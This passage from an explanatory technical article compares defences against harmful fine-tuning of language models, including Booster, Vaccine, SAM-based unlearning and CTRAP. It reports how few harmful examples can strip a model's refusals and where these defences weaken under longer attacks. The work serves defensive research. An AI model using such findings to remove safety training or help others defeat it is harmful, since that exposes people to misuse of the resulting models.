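# One-step weight perturbations as stand-ins for multi-step harmful fine-tuning attacks

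## What does a one-step weight perturbation stand in for?

A harmful fine-tuning attack further trains a safety-trained language model until it complies with harmful requests. One family of defences prepares a model for such an attack by simulating a very small piece of it during the developer's own training. The defence computes a single bounded change to the model's weights along one gradient (a one-step perturbation) and trains the model to stay safe after that change. A real attacker makes hundreds or thousands of changes, each starting from where the last one ended. The single change has to stand in for all of them, and researchers disagree about how well it does.

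### Weights, loss and gradient steps

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses its weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers, to assign a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures prediction error. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over many tokens. A correct token given a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller dataset of prompts and answers. According to the University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course*, only the answer counts towards the loss, and the prompt serves as context.

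The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Moving the weights a short way against the gradient therefore lowers the loss. In its simplest form a gradient step is

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − η g(wₜ)

where wₜ stands for the weights after t steps, g for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. The rule that turns gradients into weight changes is the optimiser. Plain stochastic gradient descent applies the formula as it stands, while AdamW, the usual choice for language models, keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the change to each weight separately.

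Computing the gradient over a whole dataset at every step would be slow, so training programs compute each weight update, or step, from a small batch of examples. One pass through all the data is an epoch. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) ran attacks with 9,000 harmful examples in batches of eight, which makes 1,125 steps per epoch and 3,375 over three epochs. An attack's horizon is the total number of steps it takes, and its displacement is the total difference between the weights before and after it. An attack with a long horizon may still have a small displacement if the learning rate is tiny.

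### How refusals enter a model, and how further training removes them

A model trained only to predict text will continue a harmful request much as it continues anything else, so developers train it to refuse afterwards. According to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the two most common techniques are instruction tuning, which trains the model on example answers, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which makes the model more likely to give answers that human raters prefer. The safety data can be as simple as harmful prompts paired with refusals such as "Sorry, I cannot help you", as described in *Antibody* (2026), a paper on a defence against harmful fine-tuning. An attacker's dataset has the same form but pairs each harmful prompt with a compliant reply.

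Safety training of this kind changes which answer is probable, but it may leave the underlying knowledge in place. Some evidence suggests that the change is also fairly shallow. According to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), the gap between an aligned model and its unaligned base shrinks as an answer gets longer, so safety training mostly affects the opening tokens. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) compares the token probabilities of an aligned and a base model on harmful questions and identifies the 50 tokens with the largest gap as the ones refusals mainly depend on. If refusals depend on so few tokens, that could help explain why a short run of training can undo them.

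A harmful fine-tuning run can be very short. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. By their account, safety tuning had used thousands or millions of examples. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless datasets such as Alpaca weakened safety, though to a lesser extent.

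Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) tracked the effects of fine-tuning step by step in an experiment in their survey, *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned one copy of a safety-trained Llama-2-7B purely on harmful data and another purely on SST2, a harmless text-classification dataset. On the harmful data, the share of harmful answers rose with the number of steps. The model's loss on harmful answers fell even for examples held out of the training, so the model was doing more than memorising. SST2 hardly changed the share of harmful answers and slightly raised the harmful loss. Harmless datasets evidently differ in how much damage they do.

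### Who controls the training

The term "harmful fine-tuning" covers two different situations. In the first, a customer uploads data to a fine-tuning service, and the provider trains its own model on the data and runs the result on its own servers. Huang and colleagues assume in their survey that a percentage p of the upload is harmful and the rest is ordinary. The customer chooses the data but doesn't control the training process. The provider can filter the upload, choose the learning rate and the number of steps, and alter the training algorithm. The "attacker" may be a customer who never checked the dataset. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, the number of epochs was the only training setting they could change.

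With open weights, anyone can download the model and train it on their own machines. Zloczower and colleagues assume this attacker controls the data, the objective, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the number of updates. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) adds the architecture and leaves one real constraint, a compute budget too small to train a comparable model from scratch. Within that budget, the attacker can stop after 50 steps, inspect the result, and continue training if it falls short. The defender can do nothing more after release. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, argue that this attacker has many options that require few resources, and that existing defences "substantially overfit" to the attacker configuration used to build them.

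A developer applies an alignment-stage defence before releasing a model's weights or offering the model for fine-tuning. The defence can be useful in both situations, but for different reasons. A fine-tuning service provider benefits mainly because it can apply the defence once instead of repeating the work for every customer. A developer releasing open weights has almost no other option, because any protection must be in the weights themselves. Fine-tuning under service conditions, with a modest learning rate and a mostly harmless dataset, is an easier test of a defence than the fine-tuning it would face with open weights.

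The boundary between these situations has been shifting. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, a notice of 7 May 2026 closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before, and active customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Thinking Machines, an AI company, runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker, which offers open-weight models from one billion to more than a trillion parameters. According to its documentation, customers control the data and write the loss function and the training loop. This gives them much of the freedom of someone who holds the weights, although Thinking Machines operates the hardware.

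Whoever runs the training also decides how much of the model to change. Full-parameter fine-tuning updates all the weights, as Qi and colleagues did with Llama-2-7B-Chat. A low-rank update (LoRA), which Zloczower and colleagues used for their attacks, leaves the original weights fixed and trains an adapter. *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, a news item on Tinker, describes the adapter as two small matrices that modify the model's weights when it runs. For a square weight matrix with 4,096 rows, a rank-32 adapter has about 262,000 entries, or 1.6% of the roughly 16.8 million in the full matrix.

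### Two ways to measure an attack

Harmful loss is the model's average prediction error on harmful answers. Written as a function of the weights,

h(w) = average of −log p(harmful answer | harmful prompt; w)

and an attacker trains to bring h down. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts whose answers a judge, usually another model, rates as harmful. Qi and colleagues tested 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 5, and reported the fraction that received a 5. Zloczower and colleagues instead averaged a judge's score between 0 and 1 for how useful each answer was to the harmful request, which is not a share of prompts at all. Figures from different papers are for this reason seldom comparable, and the safest comparison is with an undefended model, meaning the same model with ordinary safety training only, under the same attack.

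During its own training, a defence imitates an attacker. This simulated attack acts on the loss h because a training program can compute the gradient of h with respect to every weight. A judge's verdict on a finished answer has no gradient that the program could readily use, but evaluations still need the judge because people care about the answers. The loss and the judge's verdicts moved together in the Llama-2 experiment above, but they need not. Zloczower and colleagues warn that a fall in harmful loss does not by itself show a successful attack, because a model that has lost its fluency or general capability is of little use to the attacker.

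### Sharpness-aware minimization

Much of the mathematics of one-step perturbations comes from work that had nothing to do with attackers. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, wanted models that do better on data outside the training set. Two sets of weights can have the same training loss and perform differently on new data, and earlier research had linked good performance to flat regions, where the loss stays low if the weights shift a little. Their method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), looks for such regions by solving

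minimise over w: max L(w + e), over all changes e with ‖e‖ ≤ ρ

Here L is the training loss, e is a change to the weights, ‖e‖ is its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) and ρ is the radius. Ordinary training lowers the loss at w, while SAM lowers the highest loss within distance ρ of w. The paper supports this approach with a theorem that, with high probability, the loss on new data is at most that highest nearby training loss plus a term that depends on the size of the weights relative to ρ.

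Finding the true worst point would take a search of its own at every training step. Foret and colleagues approximate it by treating the loss near w as a straight slope, L(w + e) ≈ L(w) + e · ∇L(w), where ∇L(w) is the gradient. On a straight slope the steepest way up is along the gradient, and the worst point lies at the edge of the permitted region, which gives

ê = ρ ∇L(w) / ‖∇L(w)‖

The perturbation ê is one step of length ρ along the normalised gradient. For a model with two weights and a gradient of (3, 4), whose length is 5, setting ρ = 0.05 gives a perturbation of (0.03, 0.04), and the first-order approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.25. The training program moves the weights from w to w + ê, computes the gradient there, then returns to w and applies that gradient to the original weights. The perturbation therefore affects the trained model only through the gradient computed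 at w + ê.

Each SAM update thus requires two gradient computations, so Foret and colleagues allowed the ordinary training runs twice as many epochs to keep the comparison fair. They tried radii from 0.01 to 0.5 and recommend 0.05 as a default. On the image-classification benchmark CIFAR-10, SAM reduced one network's test error from 2.2% to 1.6%. It also helped when some of the training labels were wrong. The experiments did not include an attacker trying to change the weights, and the paper makes no claims about such attacks.

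Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) apply the same formula to relearning attacks in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*. Unlearning is training meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model, and a relearning attack restores that knowledge by fine-tuning on a few of the removed examples. They represent the attack's total effect on the weights as one change δ, limit its length to ρ, and assume that the attacker's loss is the exact opposite of the defender's. The problem then has the form of SAM, and the same linear approximation gives the same single step, which is a descent step on the attacker's loss. This replaces a whole training run with a weight change of bounded length, and then replaces the worst such change with one step along the gradient at the starting point.

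### The claim in three premises

Behind the use of one-step perturbations against harmful fine-tuning lies an argument that the papers on the subject seldom set out in full. It can be put like this:

1. A harmful fine-tuning attack is a sequence of harmful gradient steps.
2. A defence can weaken the effect of one such step.
3. A model that resists one step therefore resists the sequence.

A harmful fine-tuning attack is, almost by definition, a sequence of steps. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* describes the attacker's task as lowering the loss on a harmful dataset over training steps t, up to the compute budget T. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced one of the best-known one-step defences in *Booster*. They call a single step along the gradient of harmful data a "harmful perturbation" and treat it as the root reason that attacks succeed, although in the abstract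 they write only that it "could be a probable cause". In their standard test, the attacker's data consist of 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, and training runs for 20 epochs in batches of ten. That makes 2,000 steps, with an average of one harmful example per batch. A "harmful step" in a fine-tuning service is therefore mostly a step on harmless data with a harmful component mixed in.

Weakening a single fine-tuning step is also well defined. Let w₀ be the released weights, w₁ the weights after one simulated step on harmful data, and h the harmful loss. The defence trains the model so that the drop in harmful loss, h(w₀) − h(w₁), is small. Some defences set a different condition at w₁, for instance that the model still refuses harmful requests. In either case, a developer can check before release whether the model meets the condition.

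The drop in harmful loss after one simulated step is a different quantity from h(w₀) − h(w_T), the drop after T real steps, where T may be in the thousands and the attacker may choose it. Huang, Hu and colleagues connect the two in a single sentence on the *Booster* project page, where they write that minimising the drop after the simulated step will minimise the drop after training on real harmful samples. Zloczower and colleagues dispute that such protection lasts, based on longer attacks.

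## How do defences build one simulated step into training?

Booster, the simplest design, simulates one harmful step at every training update, measures how much that step lowers the harmful loss, and adjusts the model so that such a step would lower the loss less. Other defences also simulate one step, but change its direction or the condition the model must meet afterwards.

### Booster's objective and update

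Huang and colleagues train on two datasets at once. One holds refusals and gives the alignment loss f(w); the other holds harmful answers and gives the harmful loss h(w). Booster looks for weights w that

minimise f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

Dividing the harmful gradient by its own length makes every simulated step α long, so α is the radius. The bracket is the drop in harmful loss, and λ sets how heavily that drop counts against the alignment loss. The defaults are α = 0.1 and λ = 5. For a given λ, the penalty depends only on the size of the drop. If the simulated step lowers the harmful loss from 3.9 to 3.4, the penalty is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. If the step lowers it from 1.70 to 1.68, the penalty is only 0.1, even though the second model gave harmful answers a much higher probability from the start.

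Huang and colleagues first tried to keep the harmful loss high after the step, much as the multi-step defence TAR does. Training became unstable. The harmful loss exploded, and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt.

Each Booster update needs three gradient evaluations:

1. Compute ∇f(w) on a batch of refusals.
2. Compute ∇h(w) on a batch of harmful answers.
3. Move the weights a distance α against ∇h(w), to a point w′, and compute ∇h(w′) on the same harmful batch.

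The program then goes back to w and applies

w ← w − η [∇f(w) + λ (∇h(w) − ∇h(w′))]

When the harmful gradient is nearly the same at w and w′, the last two terms nearly cancel, and the update is close to ordinary safety training.

This formula omits part of how w′ depends on w. The step starts from w, and its direction is the gradient at w, so by the chain rule the exact gradient of h(w′) is ∇h(w′) multiplied by the derivative of w′ with respect to w. That derivative contains the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that shows how each entry of the gradient changes as each weight changes. Computing the Hessian takes a lot of computation, so Huang and colleagues treat the derivative as a constant, a shortcut from meta-learning (training that prepares a model for later fine-tuning). Training then adjusts w to make a step in the current harmful direction less useful, without accounting for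 how changing w also changes that direction.

Even with the shortcut, safety training with Booster took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54 and needed 57.9 GB of GPU memory instead of 49.3. Training used 5,000 alignment examples in batches of ten for 20 epochs, which makes 10,000 updates, so Booster simulated 10,000 harmful steps. It took each step from the model's current weights and undid it before the next, so the simulated steps never built on one another.

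Booster's penalty left the model assigning a higher probability to harmful answers than ordinary safety training did. Huang and colleagues describe this side effect as strange and can only conjecture why it happens. Ordinary safety training raised the harmful loss from 1.58 to 3.92, while Booster raised it only to 1.74. The typical token of a harmful answer therefore had about a 2% chance after ordinary safety training and about 18% under Booster. The Booster model still refused when prompted, and an attacker's training lowered its harmful loss more slowly, but from a lower starting point.

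### What Booster achieved in its own tests

Huang and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024, mostly on Llama-2-7B. Their standard attack is the 2,000-step run described earlier, in which a tenth of the data is harmful and the rest comes from SST2. It uses rank-32 LoRA and AdamW at a learning rate of 0.00001. The harmful examples for the attack and for the simulated step are separate sets from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts and answers. A moderation model judged answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

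After this attack, the attack success rate was 33.7% for the undefended model and 8.3% for the Booster model. Both had about 93% accuracy on SST2. With 20% of the data harmful, the attack success rate was 61.7% without the defence and 25.5% with Booster. Booster reduced the rate by a larger proportion on two newer models, from 64.3% to 11.2% on Gemma-2-9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% on Qwen2-7B.

The most informative experiment for the question of horizon varied the size of the upload. Since every run lasted 20 epochs in batches of ten, a larger upload also meant a longer attack:

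| Examples uploaded (10% harmful) | Steps | Attack success rate, undefended | Attack success rate, Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

Between 4,000 and 5,000 steps, the undefended model barely changed, while the Booster model became harmful on another 17% of prompts. The pattern was similar with harmless data from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Booster's harmful rate rose from 3.6% after 1,000 steps to 38.5% after 4,000. The larger uploads also contained more distinct harmful examples (250 in the largest, 50 in the smallest), so these runs cannot separate the effect of longer training from that of more data. Zloczower and colleagues later separated the two by keeping the dataset fixed.

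In their longest attack on Booster, Huang and colleagues used AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, and trained on 700 examples for 100 epochs, or 7,000 steps. The attack success rate was 36.7% with Booster and 40.7% without it. This 4-point gap is much smaller than Booster's 25-point advantage in the standard test, but the harmless data also differed, so the extra steps are not the only possible explanation.

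Booster is also sensitive to its settings. The attack success rate was 4.7% with α at 0.01 but 72.4% with α at 0.5, much worse than with no defence. Lengthening the simulated step therefore did not help. Huang and colleagues suggest that an overlong step no longer resembles a real harmful step and makes training unstable. Changing λ had similar effects, with attack success rates of 25.6% at 0.1, 5.2% at 20 and 77.2% at 100. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that the best values differ between fine-tuning tasks, but a provider has to choose one setting before knowing what customers will upload. Fifty harmful examples were enough to compute a useful simulated step, but twenty were too few.

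Some of these differences may be noise. With the default 5,000 harmful examples, the main results give 8.3%, while the experiment that varies the number of examples gives 4.0%. This discrepancy is small compared with the gap to the undefended model, but it is as large as the difference between α = 0.01 and α = 0.1.

### SAM-based unlearning

Fan and colleagues apply the one-step idea to knowledge that a developer has already tried to remove. Their training uses a forget set, which is text containing the unwanted knowledge, and a retain set of ordinary text that protects the model's general ability. The objective is

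minimise over w: [max ℓ_f(w + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ] + λ ℓ_r(w)

where ℓ_r is the usual loss on the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f works the other way round from an ordinary prediction loss. Fan and colleagues mostly use negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats the forget set as examples of what the model should not produce. The forget loss is low when the model gives that text a low probability, and it rises when the knowledge comes back. The worst δ within the radius is therefore the small weight change that restores the most knowledge.

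As in ordinary SAM, the program moves the weights a distance ρ up the gradient of ℓ_f, to w + δ, computes the gradient again there and returns to w. It then computes the gradient of the retain loss on a separate batch, and applies

w ← w − η [∇ℓ_f(w + δ) + λ ∇ℓ_r(w)]

Like Booster, this method takes three gradient evaluations and drops the second-order term. Its update uses the forget gradient only at the perturbed point, without Booster's subtraction, so the model learns to keep the forget loss low there. The retain loss applies only at w, so the objective doesn't require the model to remain useful after the simulated step.

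The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta and the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Fan and colleagues ran 125 unlearning updates with ρ = 0.01, then attacked the model by fine-tuning it on a few examples from the forget set. They averaged the results over five random draws of those examples. The table gives WMDP accuracy after the attack, and higher accuracy means more knowledge returned. It includes two variants that compute no worst-case step. One perturbs the weights at random during unlearning, and the other averages the weights from several points in training.

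| Relearning attack | NPO alone | NPO with SAM | NPO with random perturbations | NPO with weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 20 examples, 1 epoch | 43% | 30% | 35% | 31% |
| 20 examples, 2 epochs | 60% | 37% | 54% | 39% |
| 20 examples, 3 epochs | 63% | 41% | 58% | 57% |
| 60 examples, 1 epoch | 63% | 55% | 59% | 60% |

Weight averaging, which does not simulate an attacker, did about as well as SAM under the shortest attack. SAM was clearly ahead after the attacker trained for three epochs on the same 20 examples, which is some evidence that the direction of the simulated step matters. SAM's advantage was much smaller when the attacker had 60 different examples. All these attacks are very short, with at most 60 updates even if each batch held a single example.

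SAM reduced general ability only slightly here, with accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, at 42% with it and 44% without. Its benefit depended on the unlearning method. After one epoch of relearning on 20 examples, SAM lowered accuracy on WMDP from 55% to 35% for a method called GradDiff, but only from 61% to 58% for RMU, which changes just three of the model's layers. On a separate benchmark of removed news articles, relearning restored most of the model's word-for-word recall with or without SAM. The recall score rose from zero to 51.5 with SAM and 56.6 without it, compared with 58.3 for the original model.

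Again, only a narrow range of radii was useful. In a test on removed passages from the Harry Potter books, a radius of ρ = 0.001 gave little protection. Raising ρ to 0.1 gave the lowest word-for-word recall after the attack, but the model scored only 23.9 on knowledge it was supposed to keep, compared with 37.4 at ρ = 0.001 and 34.7 without SAM.

### Uphill on one loss, downhill on another

Booster's simulated step decreases the harmful loss, while SAM's increases the loss the defender is trying to minimise. The two steps point in the same direction if the attacker's loss is the exact negative of the defender's, as Fan and colleagues assume. This is a reasonable approximation in unlearning, where the attacker and defender train on the same kind of text with opposite goals.

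Raising the loss on refusals changes a model differently from lowering the loss on harmful answers. Suppose a toy model responds to a harmful prompt with a refusal 90% of the time, a harmful answer 2% of the time and an irrelevant answer 8% of the time. Its only parameters are three scores, one per answer, which a softmax (the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities) converts into those percentages. A step of length 1 that raises the refusal loss changes the probabilities to about 71% refusal, 4% harmful and 25% irrelevant. A step of the same length that lowers the harmful loss gives about 80%, 7% and 13%. The first step makes refusal less likely than the second does, but most of the lost probability goes to the irrelevant answer. The second more than triples the chance of the harmful answer. A defence that trains against the first step therefore prepares the model for the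 quickest way to lose its refusals, which may not be the way an attacker would take.

The two methods also test different things after the step. SAM requires the loss at the perturbed point to be low, no matter how much the step raised it. Booster instead limits how much the step changes the loss, so the starting level doesn't matter. Because a model can pass either test and fail the other, "resists one step" can mean two different things.

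Vaccine, an earlier defence, takes the uphill direction but does not touch the weights. Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, observed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's hidden embeddings, also called activations, which are the numbers each layer passes to the next while the model processes text. They set out to make refusals withstand such shifts. As *Targeted Vaccine* (2024) explains the method, each update makes two passes through the model. The first computes how the loss on refusals changes with the activations at every layer. The second repeats the calculation with a perturbation added to each of them:

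δₗ = ρ gₗ/‖gₗ‖

where gₗ is the gradient of the refusal loss with respect to the activations of layer l. The program updates the weights with the gradient from this second pass, and the perturbation disappears when the pass ends.

Vaccine requires examples of refusals but not of harmful answers. But a fine-tuning attack changes activations by changing weights, and the resulting shifts may not resemble the ones Vaccine adds. In the standard Booster test, Vaccine lowered the attack success rate only from 33.7% to 28.3%. Storing perturbations for all layers also takes a lot of memory, so *Targeted Vaccine* perturbs only some layers.

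### Other conditions after the harmful step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, let the attacker's step succeed and try to make the result worthless. They began from a failure. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B models on 500 harmful examples, two unlearning defences (one of them NPO) slowed the attack at first, but after about 400 steps the models' harmful loss was close to that of a model without a defence. Yi and colleagues concluded that removing selected knowledge leaves the model's general ability to learn intact, and they made that ability the target. CTRAP minimises

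ℓ(w; alignment data) + λ c(w − α ∇h(w))

where c is a "collapse loss" on ordinary dialogue:

c(w) = average of −log p(e | text so far; w)

The symbol e stands for one fixed token, such as the word "error". If c is low after the simulated harmful step, the model has begun to answer everything with that word. The alignment data, half of which are helpful conversation, keep the model working normally at w itself. The simulated step uses the raw gradient, so its length is α (again 0.1) times the gradient's length and varies from one update to the next.

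Yi and colleagues tested CTRAP on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2-7B. Some attackers uploaded 100 to 500 examples, all harmful, and others mixed 5% to 25% harmful data into SST2. Training ran for 20 epochs in batches of ten with LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00001, for a total of 200 to 1,000 steps. They claim state-of-the-art protection in a comparison that includes Booster and Vaccine. Puzzlingly, they take a sharp rise in the collapse loss during harmful fine-tuning as the sign that the trap has worked, although under their own formula the collapse loss falls as a model collapses.

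*Antibody* reaches Booster's penalty from a different starting point. Its alignment stage aims for a region where the harmful loss is flat, and measures sharpness as the harmful loss at w minus the lowest harmful loss anywhere within distance ρ. Like SAM, the method replaces the search of that region with one normalised step, this time down the harmful gradient. The result is the bracket in Booster's objective. *Antibody* acknowledges that its update reduces to Booster's when λ is constant, but it recomputes λ at every step:

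λ = max{0, (a − s · v)/‖s‖²}

Here s is the gradient of the sharpness, v is the gradient of the alignment loss, and a is the minimum progress towards flatness that the update must make. If ordinary safety training already makes enough progress, λ is zero and the penalty has no effect. Otherwise the method adds just enough of the sharpness gradient to reach the minimum. Zloczower and colleagues describe a further term that trains the model at the perturbed point to give a generic refusal. Keeping the drop in harmful loss small, as Booster does, limits how much more probable a harmful answer becomes, but only the extra term directly requires the model to still refuse.

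The full Antibody method has a second stage, which reweights the customer's examples during fine-tuning and so works only where the provider runs the training. *Antibody* argues for this stage on the grounds that a defence fixed before release may fail when fine-tuning uses many steps or a large learning rate.

### The 2026 hybrid

In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) combined Vaccine and Booster in a single update. The update first computes Booster's two harmful gradients, one before and one after a simulated step of length 0.1, and restores the weights. It then computes the gradient of the refusal loss with Vaccine's perturbations added to the attention layers, and combines the three gradients. Each update takes about four passes through the model. With only 500 alignment examples, the combination lowered the average attack success rate from 45.1%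 for Booster alone to 41.2%. Huang and colleagues had also tried combining the two methods in 2024.

Akram and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 5,000 refusals for three epochs, then attacked it with 500 harmful examples for one epoch, using rank-32 LoRA at a learning rate of 0.00002. Before the attack, all versions refused every test prompt. Afterwards, Booster alone refused 50%, Vaccine alone 30% and the hybrid 20%. However, the hybrid had the best OpenAI moderation score, where lower means safer content, at 0.315, compared with 0.401 for Booster and 0.411 for Vaccine. Akram and colleagues suggest a trade-off in which perturbing activations makes the content milder and perturbing weights preserves refusals.

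The evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. The test had ten prompts, so one answer changes the refusal rate by ten percentage points. When they ran the same hybrid configuration a second time, the refusal rate was 40% instead of 20%, and the difference between 50% and 20% is not statistically significant. They also didn't attack an undefended model, so it is unclear whether any of the three versions did better than ordinary safety training.

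Akram and colleagues' choice of λ gives a particular reason to doubt it for the Booster component. They set λ to 0.001, which is 5,000 times smaller than Booster's default. In the original Booster experiments, even λ = 0.1 only reduced the attack success rate from 33.7% without the defence to 25.6%. The two training setups differ in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Booster may have had almost no effect on their Booster-only model.

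### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences by how each one represents the future attacker in its training loss. They find four templates, all of which start from an ordinary alignment loss A(w) that rewards refusals on harmful prompts and good answers on harmless ones:

- **Robust-alignment basin:** minimise the maximum of A(w + δ) over a set of permitted perturbations δ, plus a weighted capability loss. The perturbations may apply to weights or to activations.
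- **Harmful-information removal:** minimise A(w) − βh(w) + αR(w), where R penalises useful structure in the model's activations on harmful text. The defence RepNoise, for instance, pushes those activations towards random noise.
- **Look-ahead defence:** minimise A(w) + λR(w′), where w′ is the model after a simulated attack of one or more steps and R penalises whatever the defender does not want to see there.
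- **Coupling trap:** minimise A(w) plus a term that ties progress on harmful data to damage on harmless data, without simulating an attack. The defence SEAM does this by training the two gradients to oppose each other.

The methods in this section use the first and third templates. The hybrid is not among the fifteen, but it fits both templates because of its two components.

| Defence | What the simulation moves | Direction | Condition afterwards | Template |
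|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Activations | Up the refusal loss | Refusals stay probable | Robust-alignment basin |
| SAM-based unlearning | Weights | Up the forget loss | Forget loss stays low | Robust-alignment basin |
| Booster | Weights | Down the harmful loss | Harmful loss has barely fallen | Look-ahead |
| Antibody, alignment stage | Weights | Down the harmful loss | Harmful loss has barely fallen, and the model still refuses | Look-ahead |
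| CTRAP | Weights | Down the harmful loss | Ordinary dialogue collapses into one token | Look-ahead |
| 2026 hybrid | Activations and weights | Up the refusal loss; down the harmful loss | Vaccine's and Booster's conditions together | Both |

The templates overlap. Zloczower and colleagues list Antibody as a look-ahead defence but also mention its flatness term under the first template, and Booster's penalty, which resembles that term, could go under either. Look-ahead defences can also have opposite aims. Booster and CTRAP simulate nearly the same step, but Booster tries to stop the attacker's progress, while CTRAP tries to make that progress ruin the model.

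### The simulated step beside the real attack

Most of these defences were tested against attacks with many more steps than they simulate. Booster simulates one step and was tested against attacks of 1,000 to 7,000 steps. CTRAP was tested against up to 1,000 steps, and the hybrid against 125, if the attack used the same batches of four as the alignment training. SAM-based unlearning was tested against at most 60 steps in its main test, on WMDP. The methods with the shortest tests do not have the same kind of support as Booster, and even Booster's results weaken as the attack grows.

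But counting steps may exaggerate the gap, because a simulated step can be longer than a real one. AdamW usually changes each weight by no more than roughly the learning rate per step. The hybrid's attack trained adapters on three matrices in each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers, about 25 million numbers. If each number moved by 0.00002, the step would be about 0.1 long, the same as the simulated step. At Booster's learning rate of 0.00001, with adapters of the same size, a real step would be about 0.05 long, so the simulated step would be as long as two real ones.

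The standard Booster attack takes 2,000 such steps. If they all pointed the same way and the learning rate stayed constant, the displacement would be about 100, a thousand times the simulated radius. If their directions were unrelated, the displacement would grow with the square root of the number of steps and reach about 2.2, still more than twenty times the radius.

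## When does one step predict the effect of many?

One simulated step predicts the outcome of a long attack if the harmful loss falls along the attacker's whole path at about the same rate as at the released weights. Booster's penalty measures that rate only at the start, so how well it predicts the outcome depends on how the loss changes later in the path.

### What Booster's penalty measures

Let v be the direction of the harmful gradient at w, so that Booster's simulated step moves the weights from w to w − αv. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point from its derivatives at that point, gives

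h(w) − h(w − αv) ≈ α‖∇h(w)‖ − (α²/2) κ

The length of the gradient, ‖∇h(w)‖, is the slope of the harmful loss in its steepest direction, and κ is the curvature in that direction. As the step goes downhill, the slope becomes gentler if κ is positive and steeper if κ is negative. With a slope of 1, a curvature of 4 and a radius of 0.1, the slope term is 0.1 and the curvature term subtracts 0.02. At half that radius, the two terms are 0.05 and 0.005. The curvature term shrinks faster than the slope term, so the penalty gets closer to a multiple of the slope at w as the radius gets smaller.

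Fan and colleagues derive the equivalent result for SAM-based unlearning, where the loss at the perturbed point is approximately ℓ_f(w) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(w)‖. Huang and colleagues note that their penalty resembles a 2022 method by Zhao and colleagues, which penalises the gradient's length to improve performance on new data.

Making the slope gentler requires knowing how it changes with the weights. This change is given by Hv, the Hessian multiplied by the gradient's direction. Booster's update approximates it with a difference between two nearby gradients, ∇h(w) − ∇h(w − αv), which is about αHv. Booster omits part of the chain rule, but the omitted term is only of order α², because the simulated step has a fixed length and the largest part of the term cancels. The omission therefore adds little error when the radius α is small.

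Fan and colleagues' formulas don't imply their claim that training drives Hv towards zero, which would leave the forget loss smooth around the released weights. Training on the forget loss alone could converge to weights w where the gradient at the perturbed point is zero. Hv is then approximately −∇ℓ_f(w)/ρ, which is zero only if the gradient at w is also zero.

The expansion also suggests why a long simulated step can make the defence worse. With a slope of 1 and a curvature of 10, a step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.05, but a step of 0.5 overshoots the minimum and raises the loss by 0.75. Booster's penalty is then negative, so it rewards the model for having a high harmful loss after the step, and nothing limits how high that loss can go. Huang and colleagues had already seen training collapse when they tried to directly raise the harmful loss after the step. The same thing may have happened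 at α = 0.5, where Booster did worse than no defence.

### Where one step is informative

One step is most informative when the harmful loss is a bowl with the same curvature κ in every direction. Each step of plain gradient descent then multiplies the slope by the same factor, 1 − ηκ. If the slope starts at s, the drop in harmful loss after T steps is

(s²/2κ) [1 − (1 − ηκ)²ᵀ]

If two models have the same κ but one has half the slope of the other, the model with the smaller slope has a quarter of the drop after one gradient step, and also after 10,000. A measurement at the start therefore ranks the two models correctly for any number of steps.

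One step can poorly predict the effect of many even when the loss is exactly quadratic, if its curvature differs between directions. Suppose one direction has a slope of 10 and a curvature of 100, and another has a slope of 0.1 and a curvature of 0.01. By the formula s²/2κ, an attacker could eventually reduce the loss by 0.5 along each direction. A defence that completely flattened the loss along the first direction would reduce the overall slope by 99% but the attacker's eventual gain by only half. The remaining half would take much longer to achieve, so the defence would delay the attacker's gain as well as reduce it.

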